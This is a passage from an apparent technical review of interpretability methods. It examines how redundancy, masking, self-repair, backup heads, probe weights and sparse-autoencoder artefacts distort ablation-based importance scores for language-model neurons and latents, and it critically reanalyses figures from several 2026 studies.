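Six of the measured values determine the amounts in this model, which then reproduces the rows for "any five" and for layers 5 and 14 without further adjustment, including the near absence of single-neuron effects. The model is crude, because the measurements are averages over 100 prompts, and a mechanism with real substitution might fit as well. Still, the six neurons could be perfectly diluted in log-odds and look masked only in the divergence. Measuring the log-odds after each removal would distinguish this from real substitution. If the neurons' contributions add up, removing the layer-14 neuron alone would give it a score of 4.6 in log-odds, which would clearly show that it is important.

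Shilov and colleagues suggest that some groups may repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers, which would make the neurons' effects add up. They expect other groups to be circuits in which different neurons carry out successive steps.

The subset results also come from an unusual network, in which nearly all the other neurons in the six layers are missing. With those neurons intact, Shilov and colleagues report only the removal of the whole group, so the effect of losing one of the six in an ordinary run is unknown. On the 8,000 prompts, removing only the six gave a larger median divergence (4.99) than removing nearly every neuron in those layers (3.15), so some of the others seem to push the prediction away from the original once the six are gone. A single removal in the intact network could do more or less damage than the table indicates, depending on whether the other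 neurons counteract the group or support it.

### Capital cities and a constant signal

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoids this problem of scale by measuring logit differences throughout. The study started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 selected neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 91 per cent. Yavuz asked whether removing fewer of the selected neurons would have been enough, and whether removing other neurons would have worked as well.

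In smaller models, Yavuz selected twelve neurons per question and measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets. Six of the twelve had the largest measured effects when changed alone. Yavuz chose the other six for having the next-largest gradient estimates, to give neurons with weak individual effects a chance of being included.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Zeroing all twelve neurons reduced the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one by 27 per cent, and zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each of its neurons alone (R² = 0.99, slope = 1.00). No pair of neurons interacted noticeably, so the group shows dilution but no masking when measured by logit difference.

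The group nevertheless doesn't seem to encode which capital is correct. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the answers and the logit differences barely changed. The activations hardly vary between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The same neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. Zeroing the group thus removes a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for some more general reason.

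These results held for ten new questions, on which the original group reduced the logit difference by 24 per cent. They show that a group can have a larger effect than a random control, have perfectly additive effects and carry over to new questions without containing the information the researcher is looking for. Additivity only describes how the neurons' effects combine, so it can't be used to identify what information the neurons contribute.

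Finding two separate subsets of neurons that each pass a threshold, a common sign of redundancy, doesn't prove that either can take over when the other fails. For eight of the ten capital questions, Yavuz found pairs of subsets with no neuron in common, each of which achieved half the group's effect. Such pairs are unsurprising when effects are additive. If twelve neurons contribute equally, any six provide half the total, and so do the other six.

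### From Scar to Simba

The second experiment used questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to link the film to Simba and Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote twenty such questions and kept those that a model answered correctly both in separate steps and as a whole, by a logit difference of at least 1. Yavuz then patched in the twelve neurons' activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba, instead of zeroing the neurons.

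This usually switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one. Removing twelve random neurons never did. On the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Removing a single neuron was enough on eight chains in total across the three models.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
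|---|---|---|---|
| Chains where all twelve neurons change the preference | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Of these, chains with disjoint subsets that each change it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² of the additive prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs of neurons that interact noticeably | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Whether disjoint subsets exist depends partly on how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose that each of the twelve neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons reverse it, so there is room for two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, a reversal takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 chains with an original difference below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after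 seeing some of the results.)

However, adding the neurons' separate effects can't explain every case. On the seven chains that all three models answered correctly, the full Gemma group had a median effect of 1.80 times the original logit difference, and five of the chains had disjoint subsets that could each reverse that difference. In at least two of those five, then, the full group's effect was at most 1.80 times the original difference, although the two subsets' separate effects add up to more than twice that difference. Either some of these neurons have less effect together than separately, or other neurons in the group counteract them. Measurement noise, which reached half a logit in some models, could account for part of the gap.

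The slopes are also evidence against masking, which would produce a slope above 1. With a slope of 0.8, neurons whose single effects add up to 5 logits lower the difference by only about 4 when patched together, so their single scores overstate the joint effect. Selecting six neurons for their large single effects probably contributes to this.

But a slope below 1 doesn't rule out substitutes, because this patch raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 as well as lowering the final answer's by 3.7. If each of several neurons can supply "Simba" alone, patching any one of them has the full effect and patching the rest has no further effect. Denoising gave the same result for the either-or output. The same neurons could mask each other under ablation, so the direction of the error depends on the intervention as well as on the neurons.

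*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a similar shortfall under ablation in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. When latents related to the same biological pathway were ablated together, the effect was 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triples. The paper attributes this to redundant copies, and infers from the lack of any excess that the model doesn't combine signals by requiring several at once. The reverse interpretation would be more natural for ablation, since the either-or output showed an excess and the all-required output showed a shortfall. Units in sequence can also produce a shortfall.

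Unlike the capital neurons, the two-hop groups mainly affect their own questions. When a chain was rephrased, the subsets ranked in nearly the same order by effect (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The same neurons shifted the logit difference by only 9 to 18 per cent of its original size on other chains, compared with 150 to 190 per cent on their own chains. Part of the effect is disruption, because patching a group with activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the difference by about 85 to 92 per cent of its original size.

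For most of the disjoint subsets, the only evidence is the logit difference. Yavuz checked four of the four-neuron subsets for the Lion King chain in Qwen3-1.7B by letting the model write an answer. All four led to "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons. A method that named only one of these subsets would have detected an effective group without identifying all its members. Neurons outside the twelve candidates might also have the same effect, so the twelve aren't necessarily a complete list of members.

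### Neurons that never become candidates

Testing every subset is exhaustive only within the candidate group. Llama-3.1-8B has about 92 billion possible pairs of neurons in the 30 layers that Shilov and colleagues searched, so researchers have to choose which neurons to combine. Both studies rely on scores for single neurons to make that choice.

A group of complete substitutes, like the either-or units, has gradient scores of zero, so it would be missing from both Shilov and colleagues' lists of the top five neurons per layer and Yavuz's second set of six. In the two-hop experiment, Yavuz measured single effects only for the 300 neurons with the largest gradient estimates, so a fully masked neuron's own effect wouldn't have been measured. Yavuz acknowledges that the selection favours neurons that matter individually and may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

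The near-additivity in the two-hop chains was therefore measured only on neurons that had already shown an effect alone or a large gradient, and it may not hold for neurons in general. Neither study can be used to estimate how common complete masking is.

Selection by gradient scores can include neurons that single ablation would miss, as it did with all six neurons in the "an" group. In the subset experiment, removing one of the six raised the divergence by only about 0.01, whereas Shilov and colleagues require a divergence of 0.7 before they call a group necessary.

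The additive model suggests how, because in it a neuron's gradient score is roughly its contribution to the log-odds times the probability the model still gives a consonant. For the layer-14 neuron, that is only about 0.0006 when the log-odds are 9, but 0.55 when they are 2. Ten million prompts include many on which the model is less sure. And because Shilov and colleagues took the five highest scores in each layer, a tiny score could be enough if the others were smaller. A ranking by single-ablation effects might have found the six neurons for the same reasons, but ablation wasn't among the eight scoring methods they compared.

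Their check against a known mechanism gives some idea of what gradient scores miss. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons that perform addition in layer 18 of the same model. They located the directions in the model's activations that carry the result, then selected neurons whose outgoing weights point in those directions, so a neuron didn't need a large effect on its own to be selected. The 40 neurons with the highest average gradient scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. For questions about hours, months and weekdays, the scores recovered 77 to 93 per cent of the corresponding sets. A neuron that the scores missed could be masked, or it could contribute little on those prompts.

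Better gradients wouldn't help when masking is complete. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant unit. They find backups by removing the units being backed up, then scoring the remaining units again. Selecting units by their weights also avoids the problem, because an unused backup still has weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups attention heads by their weights alone, and its groups include redundant heads that single-head scores miss. Weights only indicate which units could work together, so these groups still need ablation tests.

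These experiments are also limited to small groups. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Thirty neurons have more than a billion subsets, so when a job is spread over that many, an experimenter can ablate only selected groups.

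## Ablations of large groups, and later units that compensate

When hundreds of neurons perform the same function, removing one may change the output too little to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, encountered this problem in small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, has 250,880 neurons. Mishra removed neurons individually and in groups and measured how much the loss rose on the reasoning text of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each next word.

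Removing one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. A sham change no larger than a rounding error moved the loss by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were smaller than the noise. Mishra also ranked the units on two separate halves of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, hardly better than chance. The correlation was 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups.

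### Cancellation or rounding error?

Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the joint effect on the loss of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. The sums were negative in all 50, as if removing a single neuron tended to improve the model, and were typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the joint effect. Mishra concludes that the single effects cancel out, and that this is more than redundancy.

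Cancellation can't explain the gap between the sum and the joint effect, because a signed sum already includes it. If half the neurons raise the loss and the other half lower it by nearly as much, the sum and the joint effect are both small and match. A large negative sum with a small positive joint effect means that the neurons interact or that the sum is wrong.

The sum of the single-neuron effects could easily be wrong. Group effects barely exceed the noise floor at 100 neurons, so a typical one is about 0.0001 and the corresponding sum is about −0.001. The average per neuron is then −0.00001, a tenth of the noise floor. If each single-neuron effect had an independent rounding error of 0.0001, the sum of 100 would be off by about 0.001, which is as large as the sum.

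A shared error could make all 50 sums negative, though independent errors wouldn't. Each single effect is the loss after ablation minus the loss of the unmodified model. If rounding made the unmodified model's loss 0.00001 too high, every single effect would be 0.00001 too low and the sum of a hundred would be 0.001 too low, while the joint effect would contain the error only once. Mishra ran the models in a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, so a shared error of this size is plausible. The sums may also include the gradient estimates Mishra used to score neurons, which matched true ablations only moderately (rank correlation 0.65).

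These measurements therefore can't distinguish dilution from masking or other interactions. Dilution alone would be enough to produce the reliable part of the result. If ablating each of a hundred neurons raises the loss by 0.000001, the effect is too small to detect for one neuron but just measurable for the whole group. A fairer test would repeat the single ablations at higher precision and subtract the average effect of sham changes.

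A minority of neurons probably have measurable effects, so the median doesn't describe every neuron. Removing the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, about 2,500 in the 1.5B model, raised the loss by 0.70, whereas removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. The 0.70 increase averages 0.0003 per neuron, three times the noise floor. The high-scoring group included many of the neurons with measurable effects, although the scores couldn't rank the rest.

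Another of Mishra's experiments shows that the choice of which output to measure can hide importance. When Mishra scored attention heads only by their effect on the final answer, one head received 97 per cent of the total importance in the 1.5B model. The model had nearly always stated the answer in its reasoning already and only had to copy it, so the written text substituted for the heads that had worked the answer out. Pruning the 40 of 336 heads that scored lowest left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower than pruning the 40 with the least effect on the reasoning text.

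### Removing directions instead of units

Choosing a group of 100 neurons still requires some idea of which neurons belong together. An experimenter can avoid this by removing a direction from a layer's output. For an output vector h and a unit vector v in that direction, the ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v. This removes the contribution of every neuron in the layer along v.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared ablating units with ablating directions in a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". Ablating a first-layer unit that separates frequent function words from content words changed the loss by less than 0.001. Removing the direction for that distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction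 that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions in redundant networks because ablating units understates importance.

The conclusion holds if the goal is to detect that a distinction matters, but the experiment doesn't show that the units are substitutes. Several hundred units may instead each write a small part of the direction, which would be dilution. The ratios are hard to convert into a share of the model's performance, because removing a random direction may barely reduce performance. The model also has an unusual architecture, so the figures may not apply to ordinary models.

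Larger ablations give stronger evidence of interaction. Removing the explicit-logic units from all twelve layers at once raised the loss by 5.16, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. Removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63, so large increases from joint removal aren't unique to the explicit-logic units.

Ablating a direction detects a group without identifying its members. To find the members, researchers can then select neurons by their outgoing weights, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition. The ablation also removes anything else the network writes along that direction, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the task being studied.

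### Heads whose activity overlaps

Units can also be grouped by the statistics of their activity. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured redundancy (information that either unit provides alone) and synergy (information that only the two together provide) for pairs of attention heads. They recorded the size of each head's output while models generated 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and measured how much information the two heads' current activity gave about their activity at the next step. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

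Ablating heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than ablating them in random order. Noise reduced accuracy on mathematics problems most when added to the most synergistic quarter of heads, and least when added to the redundant heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take this as a sign that redundancy makes the network robust.

The noise experiment doesn't quite support that reading. If redundant heads compensated for one another, disturbing a large group of them together should do a lot of damage, as ablating all three either-or units did. The experiment found little joint damage, which suggests that these heads matter less for the task or that heads outside the group compensate for them. The two kinds of head are also in different layers, which may matter for other reasons.

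The redundancy measure can also make heads look like substitutes when they carry different information. Its formula takes the smaller of two amounts of information, without checking whether the information is the same. Suppose the target is a pair of independent coin flips and each of two heads reveals a different one. The formula finds one bit of redundancy, although neither head could replace the other. The measurements also use only the size of a head's output, so two heads that write quite different content can look alike.

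### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can change how later units behave, and researchers first found substitute units in a language model by observing such changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, normally don't, but take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name.

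Gong and colleagues report that removing the three name movers lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they can't respond, lowers the preference by a further 0.57.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late layers of neurons that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method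 that switches units off at random during training and had been one suspected cause of this behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues also described two simple mechanisms that would make an ablation look harmless. In the first, which they call erasure, a later unit always subtracts what the earlier unit adds, so no substitute is involved. In the second, the later unit does nothing until the earlier one is ablated, then substitutes for it by supplying the missing value.

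Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text instead of selected tasks. They ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens and compared the change in the correct word's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

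Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from later heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, the network divides its final activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they advise against treating the figure as precise.

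Neurons accounted for another part of the self-repair, mostly by erasing less than they had before the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases studied. But the responsive neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the words where repair was greatest. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

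### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units counteract the earlier unit all the time, and that ablating it removes this counteraction rather than making them react to damage. A single ablation can't distinguish a later unit that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the earlier unit's activation, so Ahmad and colleagues changed that activation in steps.

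They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. Using only the weights, they identified neurons and other single directions that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. They then tested which of these the verdict depended on.

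One neuron did so in Llama, and two did in each of the other models. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Single neurons can therefore have very large effects when the task is narrow and the output is a logit difference.

The dose λ measures how much of the core's normal signal remains. If a(x) is a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner, then setting it to the value v gives a dose of

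λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the partner's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Replacing the activation by its average usually comes closer to zero dose, but pairs whose activations hardly differ can still receive a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such uncontrolled doses account for the earlier measurements of self-repair. This could explain some of the variation from word to word, although they didn't repeat the experiments on ordinary text.

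At each dose they measured what a later direction contributed. They gave it the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here γ is the strength of a direction's response to the core, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. Directions with a negative γ are called counterweights, and those with a positive γ are called relays.

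Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each direction at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. A unit that stayed inactive until the core had lost most of its signal would have shown a flat stretch followed by a rise, rather than a straight line.

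One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements, and +3.9 at the strongest dose. At negative doses the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a unit that opposes the core pushes towards the right one. The change of sign therefore doesn't mean that the counterweight took over the core's function.

Three further results support the idea of a fixed connection. Directions whose incoming weights better matched the core's outgoing weights tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), although the match doesn't predict the slope's sign. The models showed the same response before instruction training. Rescaling the final vector accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

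In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both neurons shifted the later directions by more than the sum of the shifts from weakening each one alone. Each neuron apparently preserves part of the signal when an experimenter changes only the other. Single interventions therefore understate the pair's combined influence on later units, even in this study, which attributes apparent repair to opposition.

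The study covers one task and one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues also considered only directions with a visible connection to words about truth, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays depends on that choice.

### Why opposing units are not substitutes

If later units compensate by no longer opposing the ablated unit, ablation doesn't understate what the model loses. In the earlier example, a core unit adds 1 and a later unit subtracts 0.7. Ablating the core lowers the total by 0.3, and ablating both units lowers it by the same amount, so there is no hidden group to find.

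Suppose the second unit is instead a backup, which adds nothing to the output while the core is active and 0.7 once the core is ablated. Ablating the core alone still lowers the output by 0.3, but ablating both units lowers it by the full 1. In this case, the score from ablating the core alone understates the importance of the job. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour must also find the backup. Removing an opponent would strengthen the behaviour, so an opponent doesn't belong on a list of units that share the job.

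A negative slope doesn't distinguish an opponent from a backup. As the dose falls from 1 to 0, the opponent's contribution rises from −0.7 to 0 and the backup's rises from 0 to 0.7. If they respond in proportion, both have a slope of −0.7. The "own" term does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the opponent and 0.7 for the backup.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test follow the straight line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. They may be right about the connection, but that doesn't make the backup heads opponents. Release alone can raise an opponent's contribution only to zero, while the backup heads' combined contribution started above zero and tripled.

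*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already distinguished negative heads from backup heads. Negative heads attend to a name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit less. Backup heads raise the logit of the name they attend to, and they attend to it more when the name movers' output is removed. Both responses follow from connections that exist before any ablation, but only the negative heads lower the answer's logit. In this task, two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the repair.

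*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the repair in larger models into three parts: released suppression (suppressing heads subtract less after the ablation), changes in all other heads and neurons, and rescaling. Removing ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which released suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and neurons 0.51. The known suppressing heads subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so their release could not have supplied the whole repair. The 0.51 may still include released suppression from units that the tests for suppressing heads missed.

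They also held selected heads at their normal outputs after the ablation. The table gives the results in logits for six sizes of the Pythia model. A negative loss means the model's preference for the right name grew.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all responses | Backup heads held | Backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
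| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, most of the compensation disappears only when the suppressing heads can't respond, so the apparent repair is mainly those heads suppressing less. In the 12B model, the backup heads matter more, but the model recovers only about a third of the loss. Ablation scores are thus closer to the ablated heads' direct contributions in large models than in small ones. Backup is also more spread out in the 12B model, where it took 34 heads to supply 90 per cent of the positive response, compared with one head in the 1B model.

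Even strong repair may not hide which units matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance varies so much between heads that the important ones often stay near the top of the ranking, even when repair reduces their measured importance by a large proportion. Borderline heads can still be missed.

Finding the backups requires a second round of ablations. Gong and colleagues remove the name movers, then rank each remaining head by how much its effect grows. Heads that oppose the name movers should rank low, because their effect shrinks when the name movers are gone. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to 40 per cent, so it finds substitutes only for the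 units already removed.

The ranking was less accurate in twelve tests on other prompts and kinds of head, where it correlated only weakly with the repair each head actually carried (0.12 on average).

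## Probes, regressions and sparse-autoencoder latents

A probe is a regression on recorded activations that predicts, for example, whether each noun in a set of sentences is plural. Correlated neurons take weight from each other in a probe, just as the rain gauges took splits from each other, so a neuron's score depends on the fitting method as well as on the network.

### Ranking neurons by probe weight

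*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) fitted logistic regressions with an elastic-net penalty and ranked the neurons for each label by the absolute size of their weights. The lasso part of the penalty helps pick out a few focused neurons, while the squared part helps capture properties spread over many. The squared part also divides the weight equally among identical neurons, so each gets a smaller weight than it would alone and can rank lower.

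The paper chose the strength of the two penalties by ablating weights in the trained probe. It preferred settings where the top-ranked neurons predicted much better than the bottom-ranked ones and where the penalties reduced accuracy only slightly. This test can't reveal duplicate neurons that the probe left out, because a neuron with a weight of zero adds nothing to the probe's predictions, even if it duplicates the top-ranked neuron.

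Researchers usually judged such rankings by letting the probe predict from only the k highest-ranked neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) argues that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. To separate the two, it combined the probe from one method with the ranking from another. A probe based on normal distributions was generally more accurate but less selective, which suggests that it partly memorised the task. In some cases a deliberately poor ranking gave better accuracy than a good one.

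A ranking also scores better on accuracy when it keeps only one member of a correlated group than when it puts all of them at the top, because near-copies waste places on a short list, as they did in the ControlBurn benchmark.

### What a probe weight predicts about an intervention

A probe can also give a high weight to a unit that the network doesn't use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two units always have the same activation, and the output equals the activation of the second. A probe that reads only the first unit gives it a coefficient of 1, but changing that unit alone doesn't change the output.

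They compare the probe's prediction with what they call the intervention attribution,

α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ].

H is the network's activations on a prompt, F is the output, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to the activations, and E is the average over prompts. This is gradient attribution for a specified intervention. The two predictions differ for three reasons. The first is correlation with other activations, as in the example. The second is curvature. If the output is the cube of an activation that is either −1 or 1, a line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. The third arises when the size of the change and the network's sensitivity vary together across prompts, as they can in ablation.

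Guo and colleagues compared probe coefficients with attributions for sparse-autoencoder latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. They first selected latents using a statistical importance score designed for correlated predictors. The median attribution for these latents was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. They then selected other latents with large coefficients and pushed the activations slightly along each latent's direction. The median change in the output was less than 1 per cent of what the coefficient predicted, while the gradient predicted the change almost exactly.

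The experimental design probably enlarges this gap. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only if they had the same answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in each group. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost every unit is correlated with many others within a group. Mixing the groups would not have helped, because the probe would then mostly have measured differences between answers.

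Ablations gave a similar result. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. A prediction of zero counts as wrong here. The probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it often predicted zero for latents that are never active there. Its poor result therefore has causes other than correlation.

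The probe in these comparisons reads one latent at a time, so every copy gets the full coefficient, just as every gauge got the full score when the other four were removed. Unused copies therefore score as well as used ones. Masked substitutes would look the same as unused copies, since both would have a large probe coefficient and an ablation effect of zero.

Joint ablation can distinguish unused copies from masked substitutes. Guo and colleagues used different scores to select sets of up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating those chosen by probe coefficient. If the high coefficients had mostly belonged to masked groups, ablating ten latents together should often have revealed a large effect, unless the groups were larger than the sets. The result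 suggests that most of the gap comes from latents that accompany the relevant ones but contribute little.

### How an autoencoder divides and mixes concepts

Latents are themselves the result of a fitting process. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a dictionary can achieve this without assigning one latent to each concept. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three common departures:

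- In feature splitting, a broad concept such as punctuation breaks up into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no latent represents punctuation in general.
- In feature absorption, a general latent stays but develops gaps. A latent for numbers may stop responding to dates and percentages once other latents specialise in them.
- In feature composition, one latent represents a frequent combination such as "red triangle", which takes one active latent where separate latents for colour and shape would take two.

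Splitting and absorption divide a concept's average importance among several latents, but those latents can't substitute for one another. Suppose the general latent for numbers responds to 60 per cent of numbers, a latent for dates to another 30 per cent and one for percentages to the remaining 10 per cent. If each number affects the output equally, ablating the three latents separately gives average effects in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which add up to the concept's full effect. A lasso probe for numbers would need only one of several copies, but it needs all three of these latents because none is active where the others are. It is most likely to miss the latent for percentages, which explains so little of the variation that a strong penalty can remove it.

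Correlation matters more when the autoencoder is allowed too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with artificial activations built from known concepts. Their smallest example has five concepts, each with its own direction and present 40 per cent of the time, so two are present on average. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned the five directions exactly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each acquired a component of the first concept's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first concept instead tended not to occur with the others, the added component was negative.

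The mixture reconstructs the activations better than the correct dictionary does, so it isn't a failure of training. In a larger example with 50 concepts, of which 11 are present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the autoencoder to five active latents. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error. Researchers often compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct one.

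When a sparse-autoencoder latent mixes concepts, one concept can be credited with another's effect. Suppose concept A adds 2 to a logit and concept B adds nothing, but the latent for B contains 0.3 of A's direction. Ablating that latent when its activation is 1 lowers the logit by 0.6, so B appears to matter. The score is correct for the latent but misleading about B. Similarly, a predictor with no effect of its own can gain importance in a random forest because it is correlated with predictors that do have an effect.

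Setting the limit on active latents too high also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the limit at which the latents' directions overlap least. This recovered the true number in the artificial data, and in Gemma-2-2B, probes that use only a few latents performed best at that limit. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents. If so, mixing between correlated concepts affects many published importance scores for latents.

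### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models the most important latents usually don't reappear when a second autoencoder is trained on the same network from a different random start. They measured each latent's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set that latent to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

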